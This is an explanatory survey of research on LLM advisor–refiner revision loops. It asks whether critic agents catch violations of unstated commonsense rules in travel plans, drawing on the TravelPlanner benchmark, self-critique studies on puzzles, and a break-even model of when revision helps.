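# Whether advisor and refiner agents can catch errors against unstated commonsense rules

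## The revision loop and the unstated rules of a travel plan

An advisor–refiner loop has language models, the programs behind chatbots, improve a piece of work after the first draft. It splits the job between agents, which are language models that each have a set role and sometimes tools such as a search engine. A planner writes a draft, an advisor writes feedback on it, and a refiner rewrites the draft using that feedback. One pass of feedback and revision is a round, and many systems run several. Few papers use these names, and the advisor may instead be called a critic, checker, judge or feedback generator. Often a single model fills every role under different instructions.

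The loop rests on the assumption that faults are easier to recognise than to avoid. That seems reasonable when the rules are written down. If a client asks for a 200-word notice and receives 300 words, any careful reader can find the fault by counting. It is much less clear what happens when the draft breaks a rule that nobody wrote down because it seemed obvious, and travel planning has many such rules.

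Suppose a woman in Columbus, Ohio, asks for a three-day trip to Nashville on a $900 budget and receives this plan.

| Day | Travel | Sights | Meals | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Morning flight from Columbus to Nashville | Art museum | Lunch at a diner, dinner at a barbecue place | Guesthouse by the river |
| 2 | None | Botanical garden, record museum | Café, noodle bar, Italian restaurant | Guesthouse by the river |
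| 3 | Drives her car home to Columbus, about six hours | None | Breakfast at a bakery | Home |

The plan has her driving on day 3, but she flew to Nashville and her car is in Columbus. The days are full without being rushed, the meals vary, and the total is under $900. Her request doesn't say that she can't drive a car she left at home, and it would be odd to include such a rule, so an advisor that goes through the request item by item will find nothing wrong.

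### How the loop runs

Madaan and colleagues (2023) described the loop in roughly its present form in *Self-Refine*. They used one model in every role and changed only the prompt, the text that instructs the model.

1. The model receives the task with a few worked examples and writes a first answer.
2. The same model receives the task and the answer, along with examples of useful criticism, and comments on the answer. The examples steer it towards comments that point at a particular phrase and propose a particular change.
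3. The model receives the task again, with all the earlier drafts and comments, and writes a new version. It gets the whole history so that it can avoid repeating an old mistake.
4. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in these experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal to stop.

The loop stops when the advisor reports no problems. If the advisor overlooks a broken unstated rule, such as the missing car, the traveller receives an approved but faulty plan.

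Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks, with very uneven gains. One task required a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts. The score of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, rose from 15 to 45 on this task, where the requirement is explicit and a forgotten word is easy to spot. On mathematics problems, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and the two weaker models gained at most 0.2 points. These gains were small because the advisor missed most of the errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of the problems, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it could have caught at most a quarter of the wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gains exceeded five points.

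They also read 70 runs from mathematics and code optimisation by hand, half of them failures. In 33% of the failures, the feedback gave the wrong location for the error, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. The refiner mishandled good advice in only 6%, or two of the 35 failures. The sample is small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and reached a similar view, that the bottleneck is writing the feedback. They found no reliable evidence that a model can correct itself through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to the method, for instance because the answer splits into parts that the model can check one at a time. Reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, did help. A travel plan also splits into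 parts, but some of its rules are about how those parts fit together.

### What makes an error obvious

An error can be obvious in three different ways, so it is imprecise to say that models catch obvious errors and miss subtle ones. The rule may be *stated*, in the task or in the user's request. Checkers may *agree*, in that any two people who understood the plan would call the error a violation. Or the error may be *local*, visible in one line or one day's entry without comparing distant parts of the plan. An error can have one of these properties without the others, as some invented cases show.

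| Rule stated? | Would checkers agree? | Where the violation shows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | In one place | The traveller rules out flying, and day 1 lists a flight |
| Yes | Yes | Across the plan | The costs of five days add up to more than the budget |
| Yes | No | In one place | She asks for a "charming" hotel and gets a well-reviewed chain motel |
| No | Yes | In one place | Day 3 has an early flight home, then lunch in the city she has left |
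| No | Yes | Across the plan | The guesthouse has a three-night minimum, and the plan has her there for two |
| No | No | Across the plan | She eats at the same café on day 1 and day 4 |

A logic puzzle and a travel plan usually differ in several ways at once. The puzzle lists its rules, nobody disputes a violation, and a single line is often enough to reveal one. If a revision loop works on the puzzle and fails on the travel plan, that alone doesn't tell us which difference mattered. The budget is a useful test because the traveller states it, so an advisor that misses an overspend has failed to add up the costs rather than missed an unstated rule.

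An advisor that doesn't flag the repeated café may not have missed anything, because many people go back to a café they liked. Even the Nashville plan is arguable, because a generous reader could assume a hire car, although the plan mentions none and leaves its cost out of the total. When an experiment treats such cases as errors, a low detection rate can reflect disagreement about what counts as an error as well as inattention.

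A rule missing from a traveller's request can still appear in the advisor's instructions. In *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?* (2024), which calls the advisor the Feedback Generator and the refiner the Refiner Agent, the advisor's prompt lists the commonsense rules with descriptions. This design tests whether an advisor can apply rules it has been given. It doesn't test whether the advisor would have thought of them itself, which is probably harder.

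### TravelPlanner

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring) that made it possible to measure whether plans follow these rules. It has 1,225 requests: 45 for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for the final test. Trips last three, five or seven days and cover one, two or three cities. Graduate students spent about 12 minutes per request writing a plan that passes every check, so every request has a solution.

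The benchmark runs in two modes. In the two-stage mode, the agent gets the request and a set of search tools, and must look up flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and rooms in a fixed database of nearly four million records. In the sole-planning mode, it gets the request and the relevant listings, and only has to plan. The standard planning prompt adds a sample plan showing the format and a remark that "all details should align with commonsense".

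The user's own requirements are the *hard constraints*, which cover five things: the budget, the cuisine, the room type (an entire room, say), the accommodation's house rules (on pets, smoking, parties, visitors and children under ten) and the means of transport ("no flights" or "no self-driving"). An easy request is for one traveller and sets only a budget. A medium request is for a group and adds one requirement. A hard request contains three requirements from the wider pool.

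The eight *commonsense constraints* apply to every plan, whatever the user wrote. The next table gives an example violation of each constraint and the share of GPT-4-Turbo's test-set plans that satisfied it. Some examples are invented and others come from failures that Xie and colleagues published. The ranges cover the results for easy, medium and hard requests.

| Commonsense constraint | Example of a violation | Passed, listings supplied (%) | Passed, agent searches (%) |
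|---|---|---|---|
| Within sandbox (everything exists in the database) | An invented flight, F1234567 | 72–79 | 31–37 |
| Complete information | No dinner and no bed for a night in Tucson | 95–96 | 53–58 |
| Within current city | Dinner in Denver on a day in Alamosa | 81–89 | 67–69 |
| Reasonable city route | A trip from Oakland that ends in Tucson | 99–100 | 45–55 |
| Diverse restaurants | Lunch on day 1 and breakfast on day 2 at one café | 88–91 | 81–87 |
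| Diverse attractions | The same museum twice | 100 | 90–94 |
| Non-conflicting transportation | A flight out, then a drive home in her own car | 57–88 | 70–83 |
| Minimum nights stay | Two nights in a flat with a three-night minimum | 29–37 | 46–51 |

Xie and colleagues present these as rules that an agent should follow without explicit instructions, but their prompts state some of them. The standard prompt tells the planner to take everything from the supplied data, which is the sandbox rule. A variant for two of the planning methods adds that meals and attractions should be diverse. The sample plan in the standard prompt, the only itinerary the planner sees, breaks the restaurant rule by sending the traveller to the Olive Tree Cafe for breakfast on day 2 and lunch on day 3. The minimum stay is a clearer case of an unstated rule, because the room listings give the number of nights but the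 planner has to work out that the number is binding.

The rules themselves rest on the authors' consensus, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, and real travellers may not share all of them.

To score a plan, GPT-4-Turbo turns the text into a structured table, which fixed scripts then check. The *micro pass rate* is the share of individual checks that the plans pass. The *macro pass rate* is the share of plans that pass every check of one kind, commonsense or hard. If one plan passes all eight commonsense checks and another passes six, the micro rate is 14 out of 16, or 87.5%, and the macro rate is 50%. The *final pass rate* is the share of requests answered with a plan that meets every constraint of both kinds. The *delivery rate* is the share of requests answered with any plan, since some agents run out of steps before producing one.

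With the listings supplied, GPT-4-Turbo passed 80.6% of the commonsense checks on the test set (the micro rate), but only 15.2% of its plans passed all of them (the macro rate). Most of that gap is expected, because eight independent checks, each with an 80.6% chance of success, would all succeed about 18% of the time. On the hard constraints, the micro rate was 44.3% and the macro rate 23.1%. The final pass rate was 4.4%, and it fell to 0.6% when the model had to search for the listings itself.

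When given the listings, GPT-4-Turbo broke the minimum-stay rule most often, by a wide margin, followed by the rule against mixing flying and driving. Its plans passed the transport rule 57% to 60% of the time on easy and medium requests and 88% of the time on hard ones, probably because hard requests often rule out flying or driving. When the agent had to search, it broke the sandbox rule most often, because it tended to make up the rest when it had gathered too little information.

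Stated rules did not always have higher pass rates than unstated ones. Every request states the budget, yet only 25% to 37% of plans kept to it, a lower pass rate than for seven of the eight commonsense rules. The budget and the minimum stay both require the planner to keep count over the whole trip, and Xie and colleagues single out these two as global constraints. Comparing distant parts of a plan is not always hard, though, since GPT-4-Turbo never repeated an attraction. These figures all measure how often a planner errs while drafting. An advisor has the easier task of inspecting a finished plan, so its detection rates could be quite different.

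The original experiments include an early method similar to the loop, called Reflexion, in which a model writes down lessons from a failed attempt and uses them in the next. With Reflexion, GPT-4-Turbo met all the hard constraints on 40.0% of the validation requests, up from 22.2% with plain prompting. But the share of plans that met all the commonsense constraints fell from 17.2% to 6.1%, and the final pass rate fell from 4.4% to 3.3%. Part of the fall is due to agents that never delivered a plan, but even among delivered plans, fewer than 8% met all the commonsense constraints. Much of the contrast may be because the agent could request the cost of each day as it worked, which gave it outside feedback on a stated rule, while it had no such feedback on the unstated ones.

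GPT-4-Turbo and these scores are long out of date. The system in *AutoRefine* (2026) solved 145 of 180 TravelPlanner requests. But newer tests of the same kind remain difficult. In *TREK* (2026), the best agent, built on GPT-5.6, produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks.

### When a round of revision helps

A round can ruin a good plan as well as mend a bad one, so whether it pays depends on how many drafts were good to begin with. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are valid, meaning that they break no rule. Four more quantities describe the agents:

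- *d*, the detection rate: the chance that the advisor reports the fault in an invalid draft
- *r*, the repair rate: the chance that the refiner then produces a valid plan
- *f*, the false-alarm rate: the chance that the advisor reports a fault in a valid draft
- *b*, the chance that the needless revision breaks that valid draft

Assume that the refiner leaves a draft alone when the advisor reports nothing. Invalid drafts make up a share 1 − *p*, and a fraction *dr* of them become valid. Valid drafts make up a share *p*, and a fraction *fb* of them become invalid. After one round the share of valid plans is therefore

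p + (1 − p)dr − pfb

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. With *r* = *b* = 0.5, *f* = 0.4 and an advisor that notices 60% of faults (*d* = 0.6), a planner that gets 30% of its drafts right ends up at 45%, because the round fixes 21 plans in a hundred and spoils 6. With the same two agents, a planner that gets 80% right falls to 70%, because there are few plans to fix and many to spoil. If the faults break unstated rules and the advisor notices only one in ten (*d* = 0.1), even the weaker planner gets worse, falling from 30% to 27.5%.

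Gains equal losses at the break-even point, *p* = *dr* / (*dr* + *fb*). A round of revision helps when the planner's *p* is below this point and hurts when it is above. In the example, the break-even point is 60% for the sharp advisor and 20% for the one that misses unstated rules.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, used the same relation to analyse 29 openly available models that reconsidered their own answers. The models received no separate feedback, so his measurements give only the combined rates of recovery and harm, which correspond to *dr* and *fb*. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, recovered 35% of its wrong answers to mathematics problems and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, also recovered 35% of its wrong answers, on yes/no reading questions, and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. Yet revision raised the small model's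 accuracy by 25.5 points and lowered the large model's by 1.1, because they started at different accuracies. The small model was right 17% of the time before revision, far below its break-even point of about 65%. The large one was right 89% of the time, just above its break-even point of about 87%.

Separate measurements of detection and repair are rarer. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, derived the formula in terms of errors and estimated its parts for a checker that looks up chemical facts in databases. Across kinds of fact, repair succeeded in 80% to 97% of cases, while detection ranged from 19% to 94%, so the loop's benefit depended mainly on detection. For molecular formulas, they predicted from these rates that errors would fall from 22% to 4.5%, and errors fell to 4%.

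Their high repair rate does not carry over to travel plans, because their checker gives the model the correct value to copy. When an advisor writes "she has no car in Nashville", the refiner still has to find a flight home that exists and fits the budget. Polat and colleagues added a second detector, for formation energies (a property of materials), that could flag a doubtful value but not supply a replacement. Only 46% of the regenerated answers were correct, and for one model the detector also flagged 94% of the correct values. When models criticised their own answers on this property without tools, they made 55 correct answers wrong and fixed 35 wrong ones.

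Plans with several faults complicate the formula. A plan counts toward TravelPlanner's final pass rate only if it satisfies every constraint, so fixing one of two faults doesn't raise the rate. In another hypothetical example, an advisor reports 90% of overspent budgets and 10% of missing cars. If the two are independent, it reports both faults in only 9% of the plans that contain both. A loop can therefore fix most violations of stated rules and barely change the final pass rate.

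Running more rounds does not get around the break-even point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what repetition does, building on the split between keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). If the rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy after *t* rounds is

U − αᵗ(U − p)

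where *U* is the limit that accuracy approaches and *α* sets how slowly it gets there. In the notation used here, *U* = *dr* / (*dr* + *fb*), which is the break-even point again, and *α* = 1 − *dr* − *fb*. The starting accuracy drops out in the long run. With the sharp advisor of the example, the weak planner climbs from 30% to 45%, 52.5% and 56%, and the strong one sinks from 80% to 70%, 65% and 62.5%; both are heading for 60%. With the advisor that misses unstated rules, everyone drifts towards 20%.

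Yang and colleagues found that curves of this shape closely fitted five rounds of self-correction across eight models and eight sets of questions. Their models answered the same question again each round, with no advisor. The assumption of constant rates looks doubtful for a travel plan. An advisor that overlooked the car in the first round will probably overlook it in the second. As the rounds go on, the remaining faults are therefore increasingly ones the advisor cannot detect, and *d* falls.

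## Puzzles and schedules whose rules are stated

If the loop has trouble with travel plans because their rules are unstated, it should do well on puzzles with complete rules, where a short program can check any answer. The loop helped in some experiments on such puzzles, but in one it lost most of the correct answers it started with.

### GPT-4 as its own advisor

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problem, with 100 instances of each.

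- *Game of 24*: combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each exactly once, to make 24.
- *Graph colouring*: give every point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points match.
- *Blocksworld*: list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another, moving one block at a time and never taking a block that has another on top.
- *Mystery Blocksworld*: the same kind of puzzle with unrelated words in place of the usual ones, so that a move might read "succumb object a".

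GPT-4 filled every role. As advisor, it received the problem and the proposed answer, and either approved the answer or explained what was wrong. As refiner, it received that explanation along with all the earlier attempts and criticisms. The loop ended when the advisor approved or after 15 rounds. For comparison, Stechly and colleagues replaced the advisor with a program that never makes a mistake. For graph colouring, this program needs only a few lines of code to compare the colours at the two ends of each link.

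One of their published runs shows what went wrong. The puzzle has 14 points, numbered 0 to 13, with 17 links and three colours. The next table compares the links that were at fault in the first three attempts with those GPT-4 reported.

| Attempt | Links whose ends matched | Links GPT-4 reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9–11, 10–13, 11–13 | 9–11 (correct); 0–3 (no such link) |
| 2 | 3–11 | 2–3, 7–11, 9–13 (no such links) |
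| 3 | 0–9, 1–13 | 0–9, 1–13 (correct); 0–11, 7–13 (the colours differ) |

Giving point 3 the first colour would have made the second attempt a correct solution. GPT-4 missed this one real fault and reported three that didn't exist, and the next attempt was worse. After 15 rounds, the final colouring still gave linked points 0 and 9 the same colour.

The table below shows the percentage of all problems solved. In the last column, GPT-4 received no feedback. It answered each problem up to 15 times, and the program picked out a correct answer if there was one.

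| Problem | First answer | GPT-4 as advisor | Program says only "wrong" | Program names the first error | No feedback, 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that self-critique makes performance worse in almost all of these domains, but their results firmly support this only for graph colouring. The difference between five and three solved puzzles in a hundred could easily be chance, the difference between four and zero is not much stronger evidence, and self-critique helped on Blocksworld. The results show much more clearly that a reliable checker was a better advisor than GPT-4 in all four domains.

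### How false alarms did the damage

To find out why, the researchers tested the advisor separately on a mix of answers they had constructed and answers GPT-4 had written. They then repeated the test with a prompt instructing GPT-4 to check step by step before giving a verdict.

| Problem | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected, step by step (%) | Solved by the loop, step by step (%) |
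|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 90 | 21 | 4 | 32 |
| Graph colouring | 93 | 96 | 60 | 0 |
| Blocksworld | 81 | 15 | 24 | 53 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 99 | 97 | 73 | 5 |

As an advisor on graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly all incorrect colourings, but it also rejected about 96% of correct ones. Its verdict therefore gave almost no information about whether a colouring was correct. The rejected correct colourings went to the refiner with a list of nonexistent errors and an instruction to try again.

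The false alarms alone don't explain the whole fall from 16% to 2%, though. If revised colourings had been correct about 16% of the time, like first attempts, the loop would have found new correct answers as it discarded old ones, and its accuracy would not have ended far below 16%. The revisions must therefore have been worse than first attempts, probably because the invented faults pushed the refiner to give different colours to points that could have shared one.

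The same model in the same loop gained 15 points on Blocksworld, where false alarms were much rarer. This fits the break-even formula, in which the false-alarm rate counts as heavily as the detection rate. The false-alarm rate rose from 15% to 97% when unfamiliar words replaced the familiar ones. Both versions stated the rules completely, so complete rules were not enough to keep false alarms low. GPT-4 seems to have relied on what it already knew about blocks, or about puzzles of this type. An advisor on travel plans may have a similar advantage, because trips are familiar too.

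Even on Blocksworld, the advice was poor. When a plan contained an impossible move, GPT-4 called the plan invalid in 70 cases out of 100, but it correctly identified the move and why it was impossible in only 8. The loop still improved the score because each rejection led to another attempt, whether or not the reason given was right. When a reliable program said only that a Blocksworld plan was wrong, the score rose from 40% to 60%.

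Stechly and colleagues go further and argue that the content of feedback hardly matters in general. They attribute most of the gain to having many guesses and a checker that recognises a good one. The last column of the scores supports this on three of the four problems, where 15 tries without feedback did about as well as guided revision, or not much worse. They give little weight to the exception, Blocksworld, where naming the first error brought the score to 87%, compared with 68% from repeated guessing.

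Repeated guessing also has a limit. If each try at a colouring had an independent 16% chance of success, 15 tries would solve about 93% of the puzzles. The actual figure was 40%, so there must be many puzzles that GPT-4 almost never gets right. A checker that can only accept or reject answers is of little use on those puzzles.

On Game of 24, prompting the advisor to check step by step raised its accuracy from 87% to 99%. The loop then solved 32% of the puzzles, close to the 38% it solved with the program. Checking an expression takes a short calculation, which GPT-4 could do when it wrote out the working, though this produced 17 times as much output. The same prompt left a 60% false-alarm rate on graph colouring, even though that check consists of 17 comparisons, each even simpler than the calculation.

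On Game of 24, GPT-4 gave the right verdict on 95.5% of random expressions but on only 71% of those it had produced itself, presumably because its own wrong answers were more plausible. A travel advisor always works on plausible drafts, so tests with crudely planted errors are likely to overstate how well it catches mistakes.

GPT-4 is an old model, but false alarms of this kind still occur. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to research early predictions about AI and calculate the average time they gave. The first plan was correct, but the advisor suggested a more efficient version, and the refiner adopted it even though it skipped a step that the calculation needed. In another case from the benchmark, the feedback correctly identified a faulty step and the revision repaired it, so these examples don't show how often false alarms happen.

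### A gain that came from stating the rule late

An earlier experiment found the same kind of harm on mathematics. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had GPT-4 review its answers to 200 school-level problems. It got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the reviews once an answer was correct, the score rose to 97.5%. The model could fix some of its errors but couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

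Huang and colleagues also re-examined the *Self-Refine* task of fitting 20 to 30 given concepts into a text, where the loop had done very well. The prompt for the first draft never clearly told the model to use every concept, although that requirement looks explicit in the task. It became clear only in the feedback step, when the advisor checked for missing concepts. The researchers added a sentence to the first prompt asking for a paragraph that included all the concepts. GPT-3.5, an earlier model than GPT-4, then covered 81.8% of them in its first draft, compared with at most 67% after the full loop under the old prompt. Adding the self-correction loop to the better prompt lowered coverage to 75.1%.

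So at least part of that success came from the loop indirectly telling the model the rule. The same doubt applies to any experiment in which the advisor's prompt lists rules that the planner never received. An experiment can show that criticism itself helps only if the planner knows the rules from the start.

### A small advisor and a capable refiner

Yang, Harris and colleagues (August 2026) reported a more favourable result in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*. This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues who modelled repeated rounds. They asked how large the model in each role needs to be, using two families of openly available models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which come in several sizes. The Qwen3 models range from 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) to 32 billion, written 0.6B and 32B. In each test, the researchers varied the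 size of the model in one role, kept the largest model in the other two, and ran the loop for one round. They call the planner the generator and the advisor the critic.

Two of the five tasks have stated rules and checkable answers. In Meeting Planning, the model gets a starting place and time in San Francisco, the travel times between districts, and each friend's free hours and minimum meeting length. It must produce a timetable, which counts as wrong if it breaks even one rule. ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles solved from clues. In an example with two houses, the clues are that Eric lives to the left of the person with an iPhone and that the person with a Samsung phone lives in the Victorian house. The score is the share of grid cells the model fills in correctly. Both tests exclude the hardest problems because even the largest models struggled with them.

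The next table gives the results in percentage points. The first row is the average gain from adding the smallest Qwen3 advisor, compared with a refiner that revises the draft without advice. The other rows give the gap between the best and worst scores as the model in one role changes size.

| | Meeting Planning | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a 0.6B advisor | 9.7 to 10.3 | 7.9 to 8.0 |
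| Gap across planner sizes (Qwen3 / Gemma 3) | 16 / 24 | 8.7 / 27.6 |
| Gap across advisor sizes (Qwen3 / Gemma 3) | 9 / 8 | 3.9 / 5.8 |
| Gap across refiner sizes (Qwen3 / Gemma 3) | 32 / 34 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that performance is largely insensitive to the advisor's size. Size does matter less for the advisor than for the other two roles, but their conclusion may understate its effect. On Meeting Planning, the choice of Qwen3 advisor changed the score by up to 9 points, almost as much as the gain from using the smallest one instead of none.

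One example shows what the larger advisor adds. The traveller starts in the Castro at 9:00. Ronald is in Chinatown from 9:30 to 11:30 and needs 75 minutes. Nancy is in Nob Hill from 11:15 to 12:00 and needs 30 minutes. The draft schedules Ronald for 9:30–10:30 and Nancy for 10:50–11:20.

The 0.6B advisor flagged that Ronald's meeting lasts only 60 minutes. The 32B advisor flagged this too, and also that Nancy's meeting starts 25 minutes before she is free. The request states both rules, and each violation is unambiguous and visible in a single line of the timetable. The 0.6B advisor missed the error in Nancy's meeting even though its prompt included an example critique in which both errors were meetings outside a person's free hours.

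The incomplete advice might still be enough. A refiner that did only what the small advisor asked would extend Ronald's meeting to 10:45, keep the 20-minute gap and start Nancy's at 11:05, which is still too early. A refiner that rebuilt the rest of the timetable from the request would have a good chance of moving Nancy to 11:15 without being told. This is a guess about how the refiner works, but it would explain why a better advisor adds only a little when the refiner is strong. It would also mean that the advisor's omissions do more harm when rules are unstated, because the refiner couldn't find the missing rule by rereading the request.

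The researchers also scored samples of the advisors' criticism by hand. On ZebraLogic, 30% of the 32B advisor's comments and 36% of the 0.6B advisor's were misleading. The larger advisor differed mainly in making more correct detections.

The refiner made the biggest difference on Meeting Planning, and a weak one could make a draft worse. Of the 30 combinations of task and refiner size in the main Qwen3 experiment, 12 scored below the first draft, all of them with refiners of 8B or smaller. Yang and colleagues read 50 cases in which the 0.6B refiner had made a draft worse and the 32B refiner had done better with the same draft and advice. In 41 of them, the advice was not misleading, but the small refiner damaged correct parts of the answer while trying to follow it. In the other nine, the advice was bad, and the small refiner followed it while the large one kept the original.

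In *Self-Refine*, the refiner mishandled good advice in only two of 35 failures, but one fairly strong model filled every role there. In these 50 cases, the refiner is very weak, and the planner and advisor are over fifty times its size. Even strong refiners can leave many errors uncorrected when the feedback is accurate. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under many explicit constraints, a program detects each violation and returns detailed feedback. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its errors after such feedback, more than any other model tested, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 18.57%.

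### Why the results disagree

The experiments by Stechly and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues differ in so many ways that their different results can't be attributed to any single factor. The explanations below are inferences from the two designs.

Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Stechly and colleagues compare the loop with the first answer, while the later study's gains of 10 and 8 points are relative to revision without advice. Such revision can itself do harm, so some of the gain may come from preventing that harm, and the gains don't show how much the loop improved on the first draft. In the main experiment, none of the Qwen3 loops with a 14B or 32B refiner finished below the first draft.

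The refiner's freedom to disregard advice probably matters more. The advisors in both studies made plenty of mistakes. In the earlier study, though, GPT-4 as refiner was told that its answer was incorrect and that it should use the feedback to try again, giving a colour for every point. The refiner's prompt in the later study is also written as if there are errors to correct, but it includes a worked example in which the revision moves the two meetings that broke the rules and leaves the two valid ones at their original times. In terms of the break-even formula, such a refiner has a low chance of breaking a valid draft, which makes false alarms much less harmful.

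*Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) gives direct evidence that the wording of the revision prompt can have an effect this large. It tested revision on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with explicit requirements. A single attempt passed 95.1% of them. A second call that ordered the model to rewrite its program lowered the score to 66.5%, while one that left the model free to keep the program raised it to 96.3%. The small gain could be chance, but the loss of almost 30 points clearly isn't.

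The number of rounds is a weaker explanation. A false alarm has many more chances to spoil a good answer in fifteen rounds than in one, but the collapse in the earlier study began immediately, and Huang and colleagues saw a four-point drop after a single round.

Checking meetings may suit the advisors better than checking colourings. To check a meeting, the advisor compares two or three times that sit near each other in the text, while a colouring requires it to match a list of links against a list of colours and keep track of which links exist. It is also unlikely that the advisors simply got better. The later models belong to a newer generation, but a 0.6B model is very small, and it would be surprising if it were a better judge than GPT-4 in general.

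### When a stated rule has hidden consequences

A third group found neither a collapse nor a clear gain. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 planning tasks in ordinary prose, stated every rule, and used a program to check each step of the answers. Forty of the tasks were solvable. The researchers deliberately chose older models that don't reason at length before answering. The next table gives the percentage of solvable tasks each model solved.

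| Model | Single answer | With up to three rounds of Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 50.0 |

Five percentage points is only two of the 40 tasks, so none of these changes means much. The advisor also had little chance to help, because its instructions allowed it to report only mechanical faults such as unknown names, missing details and bad formatting. It was restricted in this way because earlier work had found self-critique of plans unreliable. Such faults made only 1.3% of answers unreadable. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the plans contained a step that was impossible at that point in the plan, but the advisor was not allowed to report those errors.

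In a second experiment, the models carried out their plans one action at a time, and an impossible action ended the attempt. Before each action, an advisor (a separate call to the same model) reviewed the proposal and could reject it. Impossible actions ended 66% of the attempts on solvable tasks with the advisor and 67% without it. The advisor's rejections were so unproductive that 15% of attempts ran out of steps, compared with 0.6% without it. The advisor judged each proposal from the same record of past events that the acting model had, and could not look up the current state.

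Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues set some of the tasks in a hospital, where the planner assigns patients to beds. Under the stated rules, moving a patient leaves the old bed dirty. If the plan later puts someone else in that bed without having it cleaned, the step looks normal on its own, and a reader can spot the error only by remembering the earlier move. The missing car in the Nashville plan is the same kind of error. A written rule that travellers can only drive a car they have with them would give the advisor something specific to check, but the advisor would still have to trace the car's location from day 1.

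## A feedback generator and a refiner tested on TravelPlanner

TravelPlanner's written version of the missing-car rule forbids combining a flight with self-driving. An advisor that knows this rule only has to notice that both appear in the plan, rather than trace the car from day to day. In August 2024, Yanan Chen and three colleagues at LG Electronics tested advisors that were given this rule and the other seven commonsense constraints. Their study, *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?*, is still the most direct test of the advisor-refiner loop on travel plans, although its models are long out of date.

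### What each agent knew

The planner was GPT-3.5-Turbo, working in the sole-planning mode on the 180 validation requests. The listings for each request average about 10,000 tokens (word fragments), so another agent cut them by around 60%, for example by removing restaurants with the wrong cuisine. The researchers also dropped columns such as phone numbers. The planner solved none of the requests when given the full listings and no sample plans, and 7.2% when given the shortened listings and two sample plans. The plans from the second setup were the drafts that went into the loop.

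The advisor had to write "success" or "fail" beside each of the eight constraints listed in its prompt and give a reason for each failure. The entry on transport gave a flight plus self-driving as an example of a conflict. The entry on the city route was vaguer, requiring changes of city to be "reasonable" without saying that the trip must end where it began.

The prompt also contained two worked examples of feedback, which may have helped less than expected. Each came with its own listings, so the advisor was given three sets of hotels and restaurants, only one of which applied to the plan it was judging. The examples came from the benchmark's training set, where every reference plan passes all eight checks. If the researchers used those plans, both examples consisted entirely of "success" verdicts, so neither described a fault.

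The refiner was GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model than the planner. It received the request, the listings, the draft and the feedback, with instructions to change only what caused the problem. Its prompt restated several of the rules, including those on repeated restaurants and minimum stays. As an example to follow, the prompt also included the benchmark's sample plan, which broke the rule on repeated restaurants by listing two meals at the Olive Tree Cafe.

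The refiner acted only when the feedback reported at least one failure. A false alarm therefore sent a sound plan for rewriting, with a prompt that called the feedback "the reason why it fails".

### Four sources of feedback

Chen and colleagues kept the planner and refiner fixed and varied the source of feedback. One source was a program containing TravelPlanner's own scoring rules, so its feedback was always correct by the benchmark's standard. Two were language models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. The last was random content in the correct format, which roughly shows what the refiner does without useful advice. Each version ran for four rounds.

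| Source of feedback | Plans improved in round 1 (%) | Plans worsened in round 1 (%) | Final pass rate after round 1 (%) | Final pass rate after round 4 (%) | Requests solved after round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the drafts) | – | – | 7.2 | 7.2 | 13 |
| Coded rules | 46.1 | 1.1 | 11.7 | 13.9 | 25 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 34.4 | 25.0 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 22.2 | 25.0 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 14 |
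| Random text | 21.7 | 25.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 13 |

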